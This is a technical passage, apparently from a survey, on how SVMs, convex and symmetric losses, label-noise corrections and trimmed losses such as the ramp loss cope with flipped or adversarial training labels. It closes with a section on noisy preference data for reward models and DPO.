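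Influence and breakdown can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. In the earlier linear SVM example, suppose the weight on the average loss is fixed and a share ε of the data sits at R = 25 with the wrong label. As long as ε is below 1.9%, the clean examples have enough spare force to keep w at exactly 1. Above 3.8%, every clean example is misclassified. For general R, the two thresholds are 1/(2(R + 1)) and 1/(R + 1). At any given R, a small enough ε has no effect, so the influence function is zero everywhere. But for any ε above zero, an outlier placed far enough away flips the classifier.

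### When kernel methods have bounded influence

Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, worked out when the influence function of a kernel classifier exists and when it is bounded. They cover kernel logistic regression, SVMs, least squares and the AdaBoost loss. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, summarise the conditions for it to be bounded. The kernel must be bounded and continuous, and the loss must be twice differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives.

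The formula in Christmann and Steinwart's 2007 paper shows why these conditions are sufficient. Only one part of the influence function depends on the added example (x, y):

−L′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹Φ(x).

L′ is the slope of the loss at the score that the clean classifier gives x, Φ(x) is the feature vector of x, and S is an operator that depends only on the clean data, the loss, the kernel and the regularisation strength. As in the pull argument, the slope multiplies the feature vector. A bounded kernel limits the length of the vector, and a bounded derivative limits the slope.

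In regression, the choice of loss determines whether the influence function is bounded. An outcome y can be arbitrarily far from its prediction, so the squared loss has an unbounded slope and an unbounded influence function. In classification, y is always +1 or −1, and a bounded kernel also bounds the clean classifier's scores. This limits the slope even for the squared loss, and Kanamori and colleagues confirm that the squared loss has bounded influence in classification. A classifier can therefore have a bounded influence function fairly easily, and whether it does depends more on the kernel than on the loss. Kanamori and colleagues add that convex losses are still not robust as measured by the breakdown point, which is why they studied an SVM that trims outliers.

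The hinge loss fails the smoothness condition because it has a kink at y·f(x) = 1. Christmann and Van Messem handled kinks in regression losses with the Bouligand derivative, which allows a function to have different slopes in different directions. They proved that the resulting influence function is bounded for several common losses, including the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than ε.

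Another approach is to bound the change in the classifier directly, without taking a limit. Write the SVM objective as the average loss plus λ‖f‖², where λ = 1/(2nC). For a Gaussian kernel and a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, Christmann and Steinwart's 2007 bound implies that replacing a share ε of the distribution changes the score at any point by at most

2ε/λ.

The bound was proved for regression, but the inequality behind it also holds for the hinge loss. Unlike the influence function, the bound applies at every ε.

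### Qualitative robustness

Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, extended the theory to a different kind of robustness. A method is qualitatively robust if a small change in the distribution of the training data causes only a small change in the distribution of the trained classifiers, uniformly over all sample sizes. A small change in the data can mean large errors in a few examples or small errors in all of them. The influence function measures only the effect of the first kind, as the fraction of corrupted examples approaches zero.

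Hable and Christmann proved that SVMs are qualitatively robust if the kernel is bounded and continuous, the loss is convex and continuous with a bounded slope, and λ is fixed. The hinge loss meets these conditions despite its kink, and so does the logistic loss. The Gaussian kernel is always bounded, but non-constant polynomial kernels, including the linear one, are bounded only if the features are. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) showed that similar robustness properties still hold when separate SVMs are trained for different regions and then combined.

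The requirement that λ be fixed is a serious restriction. Hable and Christmann also proved that, under very mild conditions, qualitative robustness fails if λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Every proof they knew of that SVMs eventually reach the lowest possible error for any distribution relies on λ shrinking in this way. With a fixed λ, the classifier still converges as data accumulate, but generally to one with more than the lowest possible error.

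Suppose an SVM has a Gaussian kernel, and 0.1% of its training data are bad negative examples at x = 25, far from all the clean data. With λ = 0.25, the score at 25 is only −0.002. As λ falls to 0.0005, the score reaches −1, just as it would if the examples were genuine. With an even smaller share of bad examples, the score still reaches −1, but at a smaller λ. The conflict arises because an SVM that can eventually learn any pattern must also fit rare examples, and it cannot distinguish the genuine ones from the bad ones.

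### Ten per cent is not a small perturbation

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) note in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* that bounded influence provides some robustness against small perturbations of the training data. But one wrong label in ten is a large perturbation. Debruyne and colleagues explain that the influence function is only the first term of a Taylor expansion in ε, the fraction of contaminated data, and that the terms in ε² and beyond may not be negligible at ε = 0.1.

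The bound of 2ε/λ covers a corruption rate of 10%, but how much it guarantees depends on λ. In the twenty-example problem, C = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.25, so the scores can change by at most 0.8. The clean scores have a magnitude of 0.98, so an SVM with a Gaussian kernel is certain to classify the clean examples correctly. With 10,000 examples and C = 1, however, λ is 0.00005 and the bound is 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything because a score of 1 is enough to bring the hinge loss to zero.

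The bound also limits the change in scores, whereas clean error depends on their signs. A small change can flip many predictions if the scores are close to zero, and a large change may flip none.

Corruption concentrated in one region can cause a high clean error even when no single example has much influence. In the earlier toy problem, an adversary with η = 0.2 caused a clean error of 20% by mislabelling every example between 0 and 2. About half as many wrong labels do nearly as much damage. Mislabelling 52% of the examples between 0 and 1.9, or 9.9% of the training set, puts wrong labels in the majority there. Given plenty of data and weak regularisation, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel follows the local majority and puts its boundary near 1.9, for a clean error of 19%. This example fits a theoretical result, cited by Xiao and colleagues, that adversarial label noise at rate η can force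 an error of at least 2η, or 20% when η = 0.1.

The damage comes from thousands of small pulls in the same direction. None of the examples is an outlier, since all the features are genuine and each example's pull is at most C. The classifier has not broken down, because it still gets 81% of clean examples right.

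## Random label errors and the choice of loss function

The wrong labels in the last example all lay between 0 and 1.9, but random label flips occur throughout the training set, so their effects on the boundary might cancel out. Whether they do depends on the loss function. With the hinge loss, they may not, even with unlimited data and rare flips.

### Noise tolerance

Manwani and Sastry call a loss function noise-tolerant if minimising its average on data with flipped labels gives a classifier with the same error rate on clean data as one trained on correct labels. The two classifiers may otherwise differ. The average covers all possible flips, which amounts to assuming unlimited data.

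The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, has this property when every label flips with the same probability η. A correct prediction disagrees with the observed label with probability η, and an incorrect one with probability 1 − η. A classifier with clean error e therefore has an average loss on the flipped data of

η(1 − e) + (1 − η)e = η + (1 − 2η)e.

Because η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest error on the noisy labels. At η = 0.3, for example, classifiers with clean errors of 0% and 10% have errors of 30% and 34% on the noisy labels. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so it takes more data to detect.

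If the flip probability η(x) varies, a mistake at x raises the average loss on the noisy labels by 1 − 2η(x), which is smaller where labels are noisier. A classifier that makes no errors on the clean labels still has the lowest average loss. But if every available classifier makes some clean errors, the one with the lowest noisy loss can make more of them than another would. In one of Manwani and Sastry's examples, the true boundary between 16 points is curved, and the best straight line misclassifies two of them. With flip probabilities of 0.125 at one of those two and 0.4 at three other points, a different line that misclassifies four points has a lower average loss on the noisy labels.

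Minimising the 0-1 loss is usually too slow, so it matters whether the convex losses that people use in its place are noise-tolerant too.

### Three points that mislead the hinge loss

Manwani and Sastry's counterexample for the hinge loss has three training points on a line, with negative labels at 5 and 10 and a positive label at 11. The classifier is f(x) = wx + b, with no penalty on w. With correct labels, f(x) = 2x − 21 separates the classes with zero hinge loss.

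Now let each label flip with probability 0.3, and write m for y·f(x), where y is the correct label. The expected hinge loss at a point is

0.7·max(0, 1 − m) + 0.3·max(0, 1 + m).

The expected loss at a point is lowest at m = 1, where it equals 0.6. It rises beyond that, because a larger m doesn't reduce the loss when the label is correct and increases it when the label is flipped. The old solution gives the point at 5 a score of −11, so the expected loss is 3.6 at that point and 4.8 in total. The minimiser is f(x) = (x − 8)/3, with a total of 2.47. It gives the points at 5 and 11 the ideal m = 1, but its boundary is at 8, so it misclassifies the point at 10. Any classifier that keeps 10 on the correct side has a total of at least 2.52.

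The point at 5 causes the problem, although it is the easiest of the three to classify. Separating 10 from 11 with a comfortable score requires a steep f, which makes the score at 5 extreme. At flip rates below 12.5%, the penalty for that extreme score is small enough that minimizing the hinge loss still separates the points.

The squared loss, (1 − y·f(x))², tolerates uniform flips. Its minimiser depends on the labels only through the averages of y and xy. Flips multiply both averages by 1 − 2η, which rescales f without moving its boundary. In the three-point example, f(x) = 0.226x − 2.290 without flips. Flips multiply both coefficients by 0.4, so the boundary stays at 10.14.

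This tolerance doesn't hold when the flip rate varies between points. With 36 points evenly spaced on a circle and a flip probability of 0.4 at twelve of them, a classifier trained with the squared loss misclassifies four points. The squared loss also penalises points that are classified correctly by too wide a margin, which can put the boundary in the wrong place even on clean data.

Manwani and Sastry saw both effects on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. They trained linear classifiers to separate one species from two others using flipped labels, then tested them on the original labels. The clean errors were:

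| Flip rate | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss (SVM) | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The 0-1 results come from a randomised search that is practical only for small problems. The SVM used C = 1,000, so it had almost no regularisation, and a smaller C might have improved its results considerably.

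### Long and Servedio's four examples

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved a much more general negative result. It covers every convex potential, meaning a convex, non-increasing, differentiable loss of y·f(x) that has a negative slope at zero and tends to zero for confident correct answers. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), is a convex potential, and so is the exponential loss of AdaBoost, the best-known method of boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules. For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and one half, they found four examples that a linear classifier can separate with a positive margin, but the classifier that minimises the expected loss with the noisy labels misclassifies half of them.

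All four examples are positive, and the classifier f(x) = w·x has no offset:

- one "large-margin" example at (1, 0)
- two "penalisers", both at (γ, −γ)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)

The weight vector (1, 0) classifies them all correctly with margin γ. The hinge loss has a kink, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but a direct calculation gives the same outcome. With γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the minimiser of the expected hinge loss is w = (1, 1.8). Compare it with w = (10, 0), which has zero hinge loss on the clean labels:

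| Example | Score with w = (10, 0) | Expected loss | Score with w = (1, 1.8) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin (1, 0) | 10 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Penaliser (0.1, −0.1), twice | 1 | 0.4 each | −0.08 | 1.05 each |
| Puller (0.1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3.4 | | 2.9 |

The large-margin example plays the same role as the point at 5 in the previous example. Whenever its label flips, a high score produces a large loss, which keeps the first weight down to 1. The other three examples then have scores close to zero unless the second weight changes. Raising the second weight by one unit reduces the loss on the puller by 0.30 and adds only 0.12 on the two penalisers together, because the puller's second feature is five times as large as theirs. The second weight therefore rises until the puller's score reaches 1, and by then both penalisers are on the wrong side of the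 boundary. Misclassifying them adds less hinge loss than raising the first weight would, because the large-margin example's label is sometimes flipped.

With γ = 0.1, this happens only at flip rates above about 16%. In general, the hinge loss fails on this dataset when γ is below 1/6 and

η > 2.4γ(1 − 2η).

At a flip rate of 1%, the margin has to be below about 0.004. So for every flip rate there is a dataset on which the hinge loss fails, but rarer flips require a smaller margin relative to the length of the longest example.

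More data would not help, since the calculation already uses exact averages. Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping the optimisation early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights solves the problem for boosters.

Adding an offset b fixes this dataset, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. All four examples are positive, so a large enough b classifies them correctly regardless of w. The offset no longer helps if we add a negative example at −x for every positive example at x, because the eight examples are then symmetric about the origin and the best offset is zero. Minimising the hinge loss then gives w = (1, 1.8) again, which misclassifies all four penalisers.

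### Losses for which the flips cancel

The proof for the 0-1 loss works because the losses for the two possible labels always add up to 1. Any loss ℓ with

ℓ(v) + ℓ(−v) = K

for some constant K and every score v behaves in the same way. If its average on the clean data is R, its average on the flipped data is (1 − η)R + η(K − R) = ηK + (1 − 2η)R. The same classifier minimises both, whatever kind of model it comes from. The hinge loss fails the condition because its sum, which is the cost of a contradictory pair of labels, grows once |v| exceeds 1. Cutting it off at a ceiling of 2 gives a ramp loss that satisfies the condition but is no longer convex, which makes it harder to minimise.

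Convexity and symmetry are compatible only if the loss is a straight line. If ℓ(v) is convex, then ℓ(−v) is convex too, but the condition makes ℓ(−v) equal to K − ℓ(v), which is concave. Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore proposed the unhinged loss,

1 − y·f(x),

which is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. It can be negative, so confident correct scores earn a reward that offsets the cost of confident scores on flipped labels. This is also why it escapes Long and Servedio's theorem, since a convex potential never falls below zero. Without some limit on w the loss has no minimum. With the usual penalty on ‖w‖², the solution is proportional to the average of yx, and a flip rate of η simply multiplies that average by 1 − 2η.

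An SVM with strong regularisation gives exactly the same classifier. Suppose no feature vector is longer than R. Each of the n coefficients in w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ is at most C, so ‖w‖ is at most CnR and no score can exceed CnR². If C is at most 1/(nR²), every score lies between −1 and 1, where the hinge and unhinged losses are equal. In the four-example problem, C must be at most 0.25. The weight vector then points along (1.3, 0.3), which classifies all four examples correctly. With 10,000 examples of unit length, C would have to be at most 0.0001, far below the usual values. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that, as regularisation increases, the minimiser of any twice-differentiable convex potential approaches the direction of the unhinged-loss solution.

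They tested the unhinged loss on Long and Servedio's data and on several standard datasets, averaging over 125 trials. On the first of these, the hinge loss had almost no regularisation. Some of the clean errors were:

| Data | Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio | Hinge | 0% | 15% | 21% | 38% | 42% |
| | Unhinged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iris | Hinge | 0% | 1% | 6% | 17% | 35% |
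| | Unhinged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Housing | Hinge | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| | Unhinged | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The figures for Long and Servedio's data call for some caution. The paper gives γ = 0.5, but at that value the minimiser of the expected hinge loss classifies every example correctly, so the experiment presumably used a smaller γ. On the housing data, the hinge loss performs almost as well as the unhinged loss until 30% of the labels are wrong.

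The unhinged loss is noise-tolerant in theory at every flip rate below one half, but its error on Iris reached 13% at a flip rate of 40% because the amount of data was limited. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that any shortfall from the best possible average loss on flipped data is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η) on clean data, where η is the flip rate. That factor is 5 at a flip rate of 40% and 50 at 49%.

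Noise tolerance also doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on clean labels is accurate. For example, with two positive examples at (0.1, −0.1) and one at (0.1, 1), the weight vector (1, 0) classifies all three correctly. But their average points along (0.3, 0.8), so the unhinged loss misclassifies two of the three, with or without label flips. Something similar happened on another of the standard datasets. The unhinged loss had an error of 19% at flip rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, while the hinge loss's error rose from 5% to 21%, so the unhinged loss was better only at the 20% flip rate.

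If the flip rate is known, it is possible to correct the loss instead of replacing it. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to turn any loss ℓ into

ℓ̄(v) = [(1 − η)·ℓ(v) − η·ℓ(−v)] / (1 − 2η),

where v is y·f(x) with the observed label. Its average over the flips equals the original loss on the correct label. For example, take the hinge loss with η = 0.3 and a correct score of 2, which should cost nothing. The corrected loss is −2.25 if the label is intact and 5.25 if it has flipped, and 0.7 × (−2.25) + 0.3 × 5.25 = 0.

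The drawbacks are that η is usually unknown and that the corrected loss can be hard to minimise. The corrected hinge loss at η = 0.3 has slopes of −1.75, −2.5 and −0.75 from left to right, so it isn't convex. The corrected logistic loss is still convex, because the correction only subtracts the linear term ηv/(1 − 2η), but it has no lower bound.

### Is the linear model to blame?

Long and Servedio's result is statistically puzzling. Minimising the logistic loss is a standard way to estimate probabilities, and when 20% of labels are flipped, every example in their dataset is still labelled positive with probability 0.8. The ideal score is therefore log 4, about 1.39, at every point, which classifies every example correctly.

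*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) traces the failure to the linear model, which cannot produce those scores. For w·x to be equal at (1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1), the second weight must be −9 times the first, which gives the puller a score of the opposite sign. Long and Servedio had themselves made a similar observation, writing that an algorithm allowed to use any function f can give all errors the same small loss by assigning every example the same low confidence.

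An earlier version of the paper, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), contains the detailed evidence. Mansour and colleagues first extended the negative result to losses that treat the two classes differently. They then built a boosting algorithm that can produce several kinds of model. With the same convex losses on Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm fails when it builds linear classifiers, but learns the optimal predictor at any flip rate below one half when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

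The same reasoning applies to SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, which can give each distinct training point any score. With weak regularisation and exact averages, minimising the hinge loss therefore gives every point in the four-example problem its ideal score of +1. This agrees with Cannings, Fan and Samworth's result that imperfect labels need not slow the convergence of a Gaussian-kernel SVM.

However, Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their argument does not address how well a flexible model generalises. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that richer models need more data. With few examples per region, a flexible model can fit the flipped labels. Mansour and colleagues also do not blame linear models alone, since the failure requires a particular combination of loss, algorithm and model. The choice of loss still matters for someone who must use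 a linear classifier, perhaps because data are scarce.

### What the hinge loss does guarantee

A large margin limits the damage. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, consider training data in which no feature vector is longer than 1. Suppose some linear classifier has a margin of 1/B, except that a share ν of the examples lie inside the margin or on the wrong side. Scaled so that the margin corresponds to a score of 1, this classifier has zero hinge loss on most examples and at most B + 1 on the rest. Its average hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average is no higher, and every example it misclassifies costs at least 1, so its error rate is also at most

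(B + 1)ν.

This is the error on the training labels. If the clean data are separable with margin 1/B and random flips are the only corruption, then ν = η, and applying the formula for the 0-1 loss to the bound gives a clean error of at most Bη/(1 − 2η). With a margin of 0.1 and 1% flips, the clean error is at most 10.2%. With 20% flips the bound exceeds 100%, which is consistent with the failure on Long and Servedio's data.

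Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can improve the guarantee of (B + 1)ν by more than a factor of two, up to an error of one half. The worst-case error grows much faster for some popular losses, at least in proportion to B² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for the exponential loss, until it reaches one eighth. This ranking is the reverse of the one that uniform flips suggest, because here the bad examples can be anywhere. Because the hinge loss grows slowly, it is close to the safest convex choice when nothing is known about the errors. Kunal Talwar has since proved that it does far better if the data are also well spread out.

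The worst cases in that analysis put many wrong labels far from the boundary. Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, showed that the hinge loss can fail under much milder conditions. Their features are uniformly distributed over a disc, a line through the centre separates the true classes perfectly, and the labels are corrupted by Massart noise. However small the bound on the flip probability, the noise can be arranged so that the hinge minimiser never converges to the correct line.

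The construction compares the correct line with a second line at a small angle to it. Labels flip with probability η in the two wedges between the lines and at points closer to the second line. All other labels stay intact. A point with a flipped label adds more hinge loss the further it lies from the boundary. Most of these points are further from the correct line than from the second one, so the second line has the lower hinge loss.

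The unhinged loss has the same weakness. Its solution is the average of yx. Awasthi and colleagues analysed that average when labels flip with probability η in two opposite quadrants and never in the other two, and the resulting boundary is off by an angle whose tangent is η/(1 − η). With η = 0.1, 5% of all labels are wrong, the angle is 6.3 degrees, and the clean error is 3.5% no matter how much data there is. The symmetry condition guarantees cancellation only when flips are equally likely everywhere, or when the best classifier has zero average loss on the clean data. The unhinged loss never meets the second requirement, because its value keeps falling as scores grow.

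### Symmetric losses for neural networks

Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid Long and Servedio's counterexample, but they can also memorise wrong labels. Researchers have therefore extended symmetric losses to networks with many classes. In this setting, a loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant, whatever scores the network produces.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, found a simple way to make any loss symmetric. They subtract its average over all C possible labels:

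L_sym(z, y) = L(z, y) − (1/C) Σₖ L(z, k),

where z is the list of class scores. Applied to cross-entropy, the standard training loss for neural networks and the many-class version of the logistic loss, this leaves the average score minus the score of the labelled class. With two classes it is the unhinged loss, apart from a constant. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, it is again the only convex symmetric loss.

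A better-known symmetric loss is the mean absolute error (MAE), which equals one minus the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. It is bounded, so it largely ignores examples that the network gets badly wrong. Early in training that includes most examples, and the network may never learn them. Lemire Paquin and colleagues combined MAE with the unhinged loss in a loss called α-MAE, which keeps a stronger gradient. They compared the losses on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. "Uneven" flips mainly swap similar classes:

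| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% uniform flips | 40% uneven flips | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% uniform flips | 40% uneven flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.6% | 30.3% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| MAE | 11.2% | 15.7% | 41.3% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Unhinged | 7.0% | 13.8% | 23.5% | 25.4% | 40.1% | 57.4% |
| α-MAE | 7.4% | 11.8% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 34.1% | 58.0% |

Under uniform flips, the unhinged loss and α-MAE clearly beat cross-entropy, but they do slightly worse on clean data. MAE satisfies the same symmetry condition but barely learns CIFAR-100, even from clean labels. This is possible because the theory describes the exact minimiser, not necessarily the solution that training finds. Under uneven flips on CIFAR-100, the unhinged loss and α-MAE do slightly worse than cross-entropy. Changing only the learning-rate decay schedule cut the unhinged loss's error in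 that setting from 57.4% to 35.2%, a bigger effect than any change of loss there, apart from the failure of MAE.

Human labelling mistakes are neither uniform nor simple swaps. On a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, α-MAE had an error of 40.6%, compared with 43.6% for the best of three older robust losses. It therefore keeps a modest advantage on realistic errors.

### Flipped labels in preference data

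The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and marks one as better. A reward model is then trained to give the preferred response a higher score. This is binary classification of pairs, where f is the difference between the two scores. The usual loss is the logistic loss, which is a convex potential. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, and its f measures how much more the model favours one response over the other than a reference model does.

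Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses both the label and the sign of f, so their order carries no information. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, used this to prove that class-dependent flips are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate. For instance, suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators never misjudge those but get half of the others wrong. This affects the average loss in the same way as flipping 10% of all labels at random. Symmetric losses therefore tolerate class-dependent flips in paired data.

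Nishimori and colleagues first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where a neural network had to learn which digit was larger from 10,000 labelled pairs. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error was 25.5% for the hinge loss, 26.0% for the unhinged loss and 13.2% for the ramp loss. The ramp loss also gave the lowest error without flips. One likely reason is that the original labels were also random and sometimes favoured the smaller digit.

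The differences were smaller for language models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets and had another language model judge how often its responses beat reference responses. On one dataset, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% with DPO and from 85.8% to 82.1% with a symmetric sigmoid loss. On the other, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO and from 63.3% to 60.7% with the sigmoid loss.

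They also tested robust DPO, which uses Natarajan's correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula, which is the corrected loss ℓ̄ with the DPO loss as ℓ. Even with the true flip rate, robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 79.7% and 55.2% at 40% flips. The correction is exact only on average. At a 40% flip rate, the corrected loss is three times the loss for the observed label minus twice the loss for the opposite one, so chance errors in a finite dataset may outweigh the benefit.

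A different correction avoids those large multipliers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the loss

−log[(exp(v) + a) / (exp(v) + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η),

where v is again y·f(x) with the observed label. Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the observed label once the chance of a flip is included. With η = 0.2 it never exceeds log 4, or 1.39, so a pair that the model ranks with great confidence against its label has almost no pull. Wang and colleagues proved that overestimating η does no harm in the limit of unlimited data. Their proof assumes that one response is always truly preferred, with no room for reasonable disagreement.

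That tolerance is useful because estimates of the flip rate vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% for real preference datasets, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most annotation noise. The estimates may differ partly because of whether disagreement over two similar responses counts as an error.

Other methods try to identify the individual wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight from 0 (reversed) to 1 (trusted) and estimates the weights during training. In experiments with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as flips became more common. The win rate also exceeded that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, perhaps because those labels already contained errors.

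Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on any such method. If people would prefer the better of two responses 73% of the time, and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, even someone who knew the true preferences exactly would misjudge whether a single label had been flipped 27% of the time. A method can reliably detect flips only where people strongly prefer one response, and recovering every flip among n comparisons requires score differences of order log n.

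Label flips that follow a pattern remain the hardest case. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which the flips depended on the length of the responses, so the model learned to prefer shorter ones. Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, performed worse than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who can choose the most damaging comparisons to flip. Averaging over random errors does not protect against this.

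## Bounded losses and trimming

Under the hinge loss, badly misclassified examples always influence the boundary. When errors do not average out, another defence is to remove this influence, either with a bounded loss, which is flat for such examples, or by trimming, which leaves them out of the fit.

### The ramp loss

The ramp loss is the hinge loss with a ceiling s:

min(s, max(0, 1 − y·f(x))).

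The ceiling s on the hinge loss is usually 1 or 2. With s = 2, an example with y·f(x) = 0.4 still has a loss of 0.6, but one with y·f(x) = −3 has a loss of 2 instead of 4. With s = 1, an example contributes no gradient once it is on the wrong side of the boundary. With s = 2, this happens only when y·f(x) falls below −1. Of the two, only s = 2 guarantees that the effects of uniform label flips cancel, because the losses for the two possible labels then add up to 2 at every score. With s = 1, they add up to 2 at a score of 0 but to 1 at a score of 2.

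For many truncated losses, if data are unlimited and f can be any function, the minimiser still predicts the more probable label at every x, as it does with the hinge loss. Asimit and colleagues cite a 2007 proof of this by Wu and Liu.

Putting a ceiling on the loss amounts to deciding which examples to drop. Write h for an example's hinge loss, give the example a weight q between 0 and 1, and charge

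q·h + (1 − q).

This expression is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1. It equals h if the example is kept (q = 1) and 1 if it is dropped (q = 0), so the minimum is min(1, h). Minimising it therefore keeps an example with h = 0.6 and drops one with h = 4. For a ceiling of s, the second term becomes s(1 − q). Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans (2006), in *Robust Support Vector Machine Training via Convex Outlier Ablation*, used this identity to prove that minimising the ramp loss is equivalent to fitting an SVM while choosing which examples to drop, with a fixed penalty for each dropped example.

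### A good minimum and a bad one

The drawback is that the objective is no longer convex. Take the earlier data with ten positive examples at 1, ten negative ones at −1 and one bad example at R = 25, again with f(x) = wx and C = 0.1. With a ceiling of 2, the objective is

½w² + 2·min(2, max(0, 1 − w)) + 0.1·min(2, max(0, 1 + 25w)).

| w | ½w² | Cost of clean examples | Cost of bad example | Objective |
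|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The global minimum is at w = 1, where it would be without the bad example. But the ordinary SVM's solution, w = −0.04, is also a local minimum, and it misclassifies every clean example. A low peak at w = 0.04 separates the two minima. At w = 0 the clean examples contribute +2 to the descent direction and the bad one contributes −2.5, so descent from zero ends at −0.04. Descent therefore gives the wrong answer from the two most natural starting points, zero and the ordinary SVM's solution, but gives the right one from any start above 0.04.

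A local search does work when the first fit is less damaged. With an offset and the bad example at R = 15, the ordinary SVM puts the boundary at 1.5. The bad example's hinge loss is then 6.4, well above the ceiling, so it no longer affects the fit. Refitting moves the boundary back to 0 and correctly classifies the ten positive examples that were misclassified.

### Robust Outlier Detection

Xu and colleagues warn that training gets stuck immediately if it alternates between w and the weights q, finding the best value of one while holding the other fixed. In the example with R = 25, a ceiling of 1 and a start at w = −0.04, each clean example has a hinge loss of 1.04, which is above the ceiling, so the best weights drop all twenty and keep only the outlier, whose loss is zero. Refitting to the outlier alone gives w = −0.04 again.

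They avoided local minima by solving a convex approximation instead. For fixed weights q, the SVM's optimal objective can also be written as a maximum over the coefficients α. Apart from a constant, it is

max over 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 of Σᵢ qᵢ(αᵢ − 1) − (C/2)·Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) qᵢqⱼ.

The weights appear here only as qᵢ and as products qᵢqⱼ. If a matrix M replaces the products, the expression is linear in q and M for every α, so its maximum over α is convex in q and M. Only the requirement that M equal qqᵀ is still non-convex. Xu and colleagues relaxed it to require only that M − qqᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, which gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time.

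The result no longer depends on the starting point, but the problem being solved now has looser constraints, so the best M may not correspond to any actual choice of examples. M also has an entry for every pair of examples, which limited the method to a few hundred examples in 2006.

With a ceiling of 1, a low weight does not identify an outlier, because the method drops every misclassified example, including valid ones where the classes overlap. For Robust Outlier Detection (ROD), Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the price for dropping an example with a quota. ROD minimises

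½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ qᵢhᵢ, with Σᵢ qᵢ ≥ ρn,

so it can drop up to a share 1 − ρ of the n examples at no cost, and the best ones to drop are those with the largest hinge losses. The same relaxation applies. Xie and colleagues, who later compared ROD with their own method on footstep recordings, describe it as a non-convex method that needs random restarts. That is true of the exact problem, but not of the semidefinite relaxation.

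### Solvers and the sizes they handle

Most people who train with the ramp loss use the concave-convex procedure. With v = y·f(x), the ramp loss with a ceiling of 2 is the difference of two convex functions:

max(0, 1 − v) − max(0, −1 − v).

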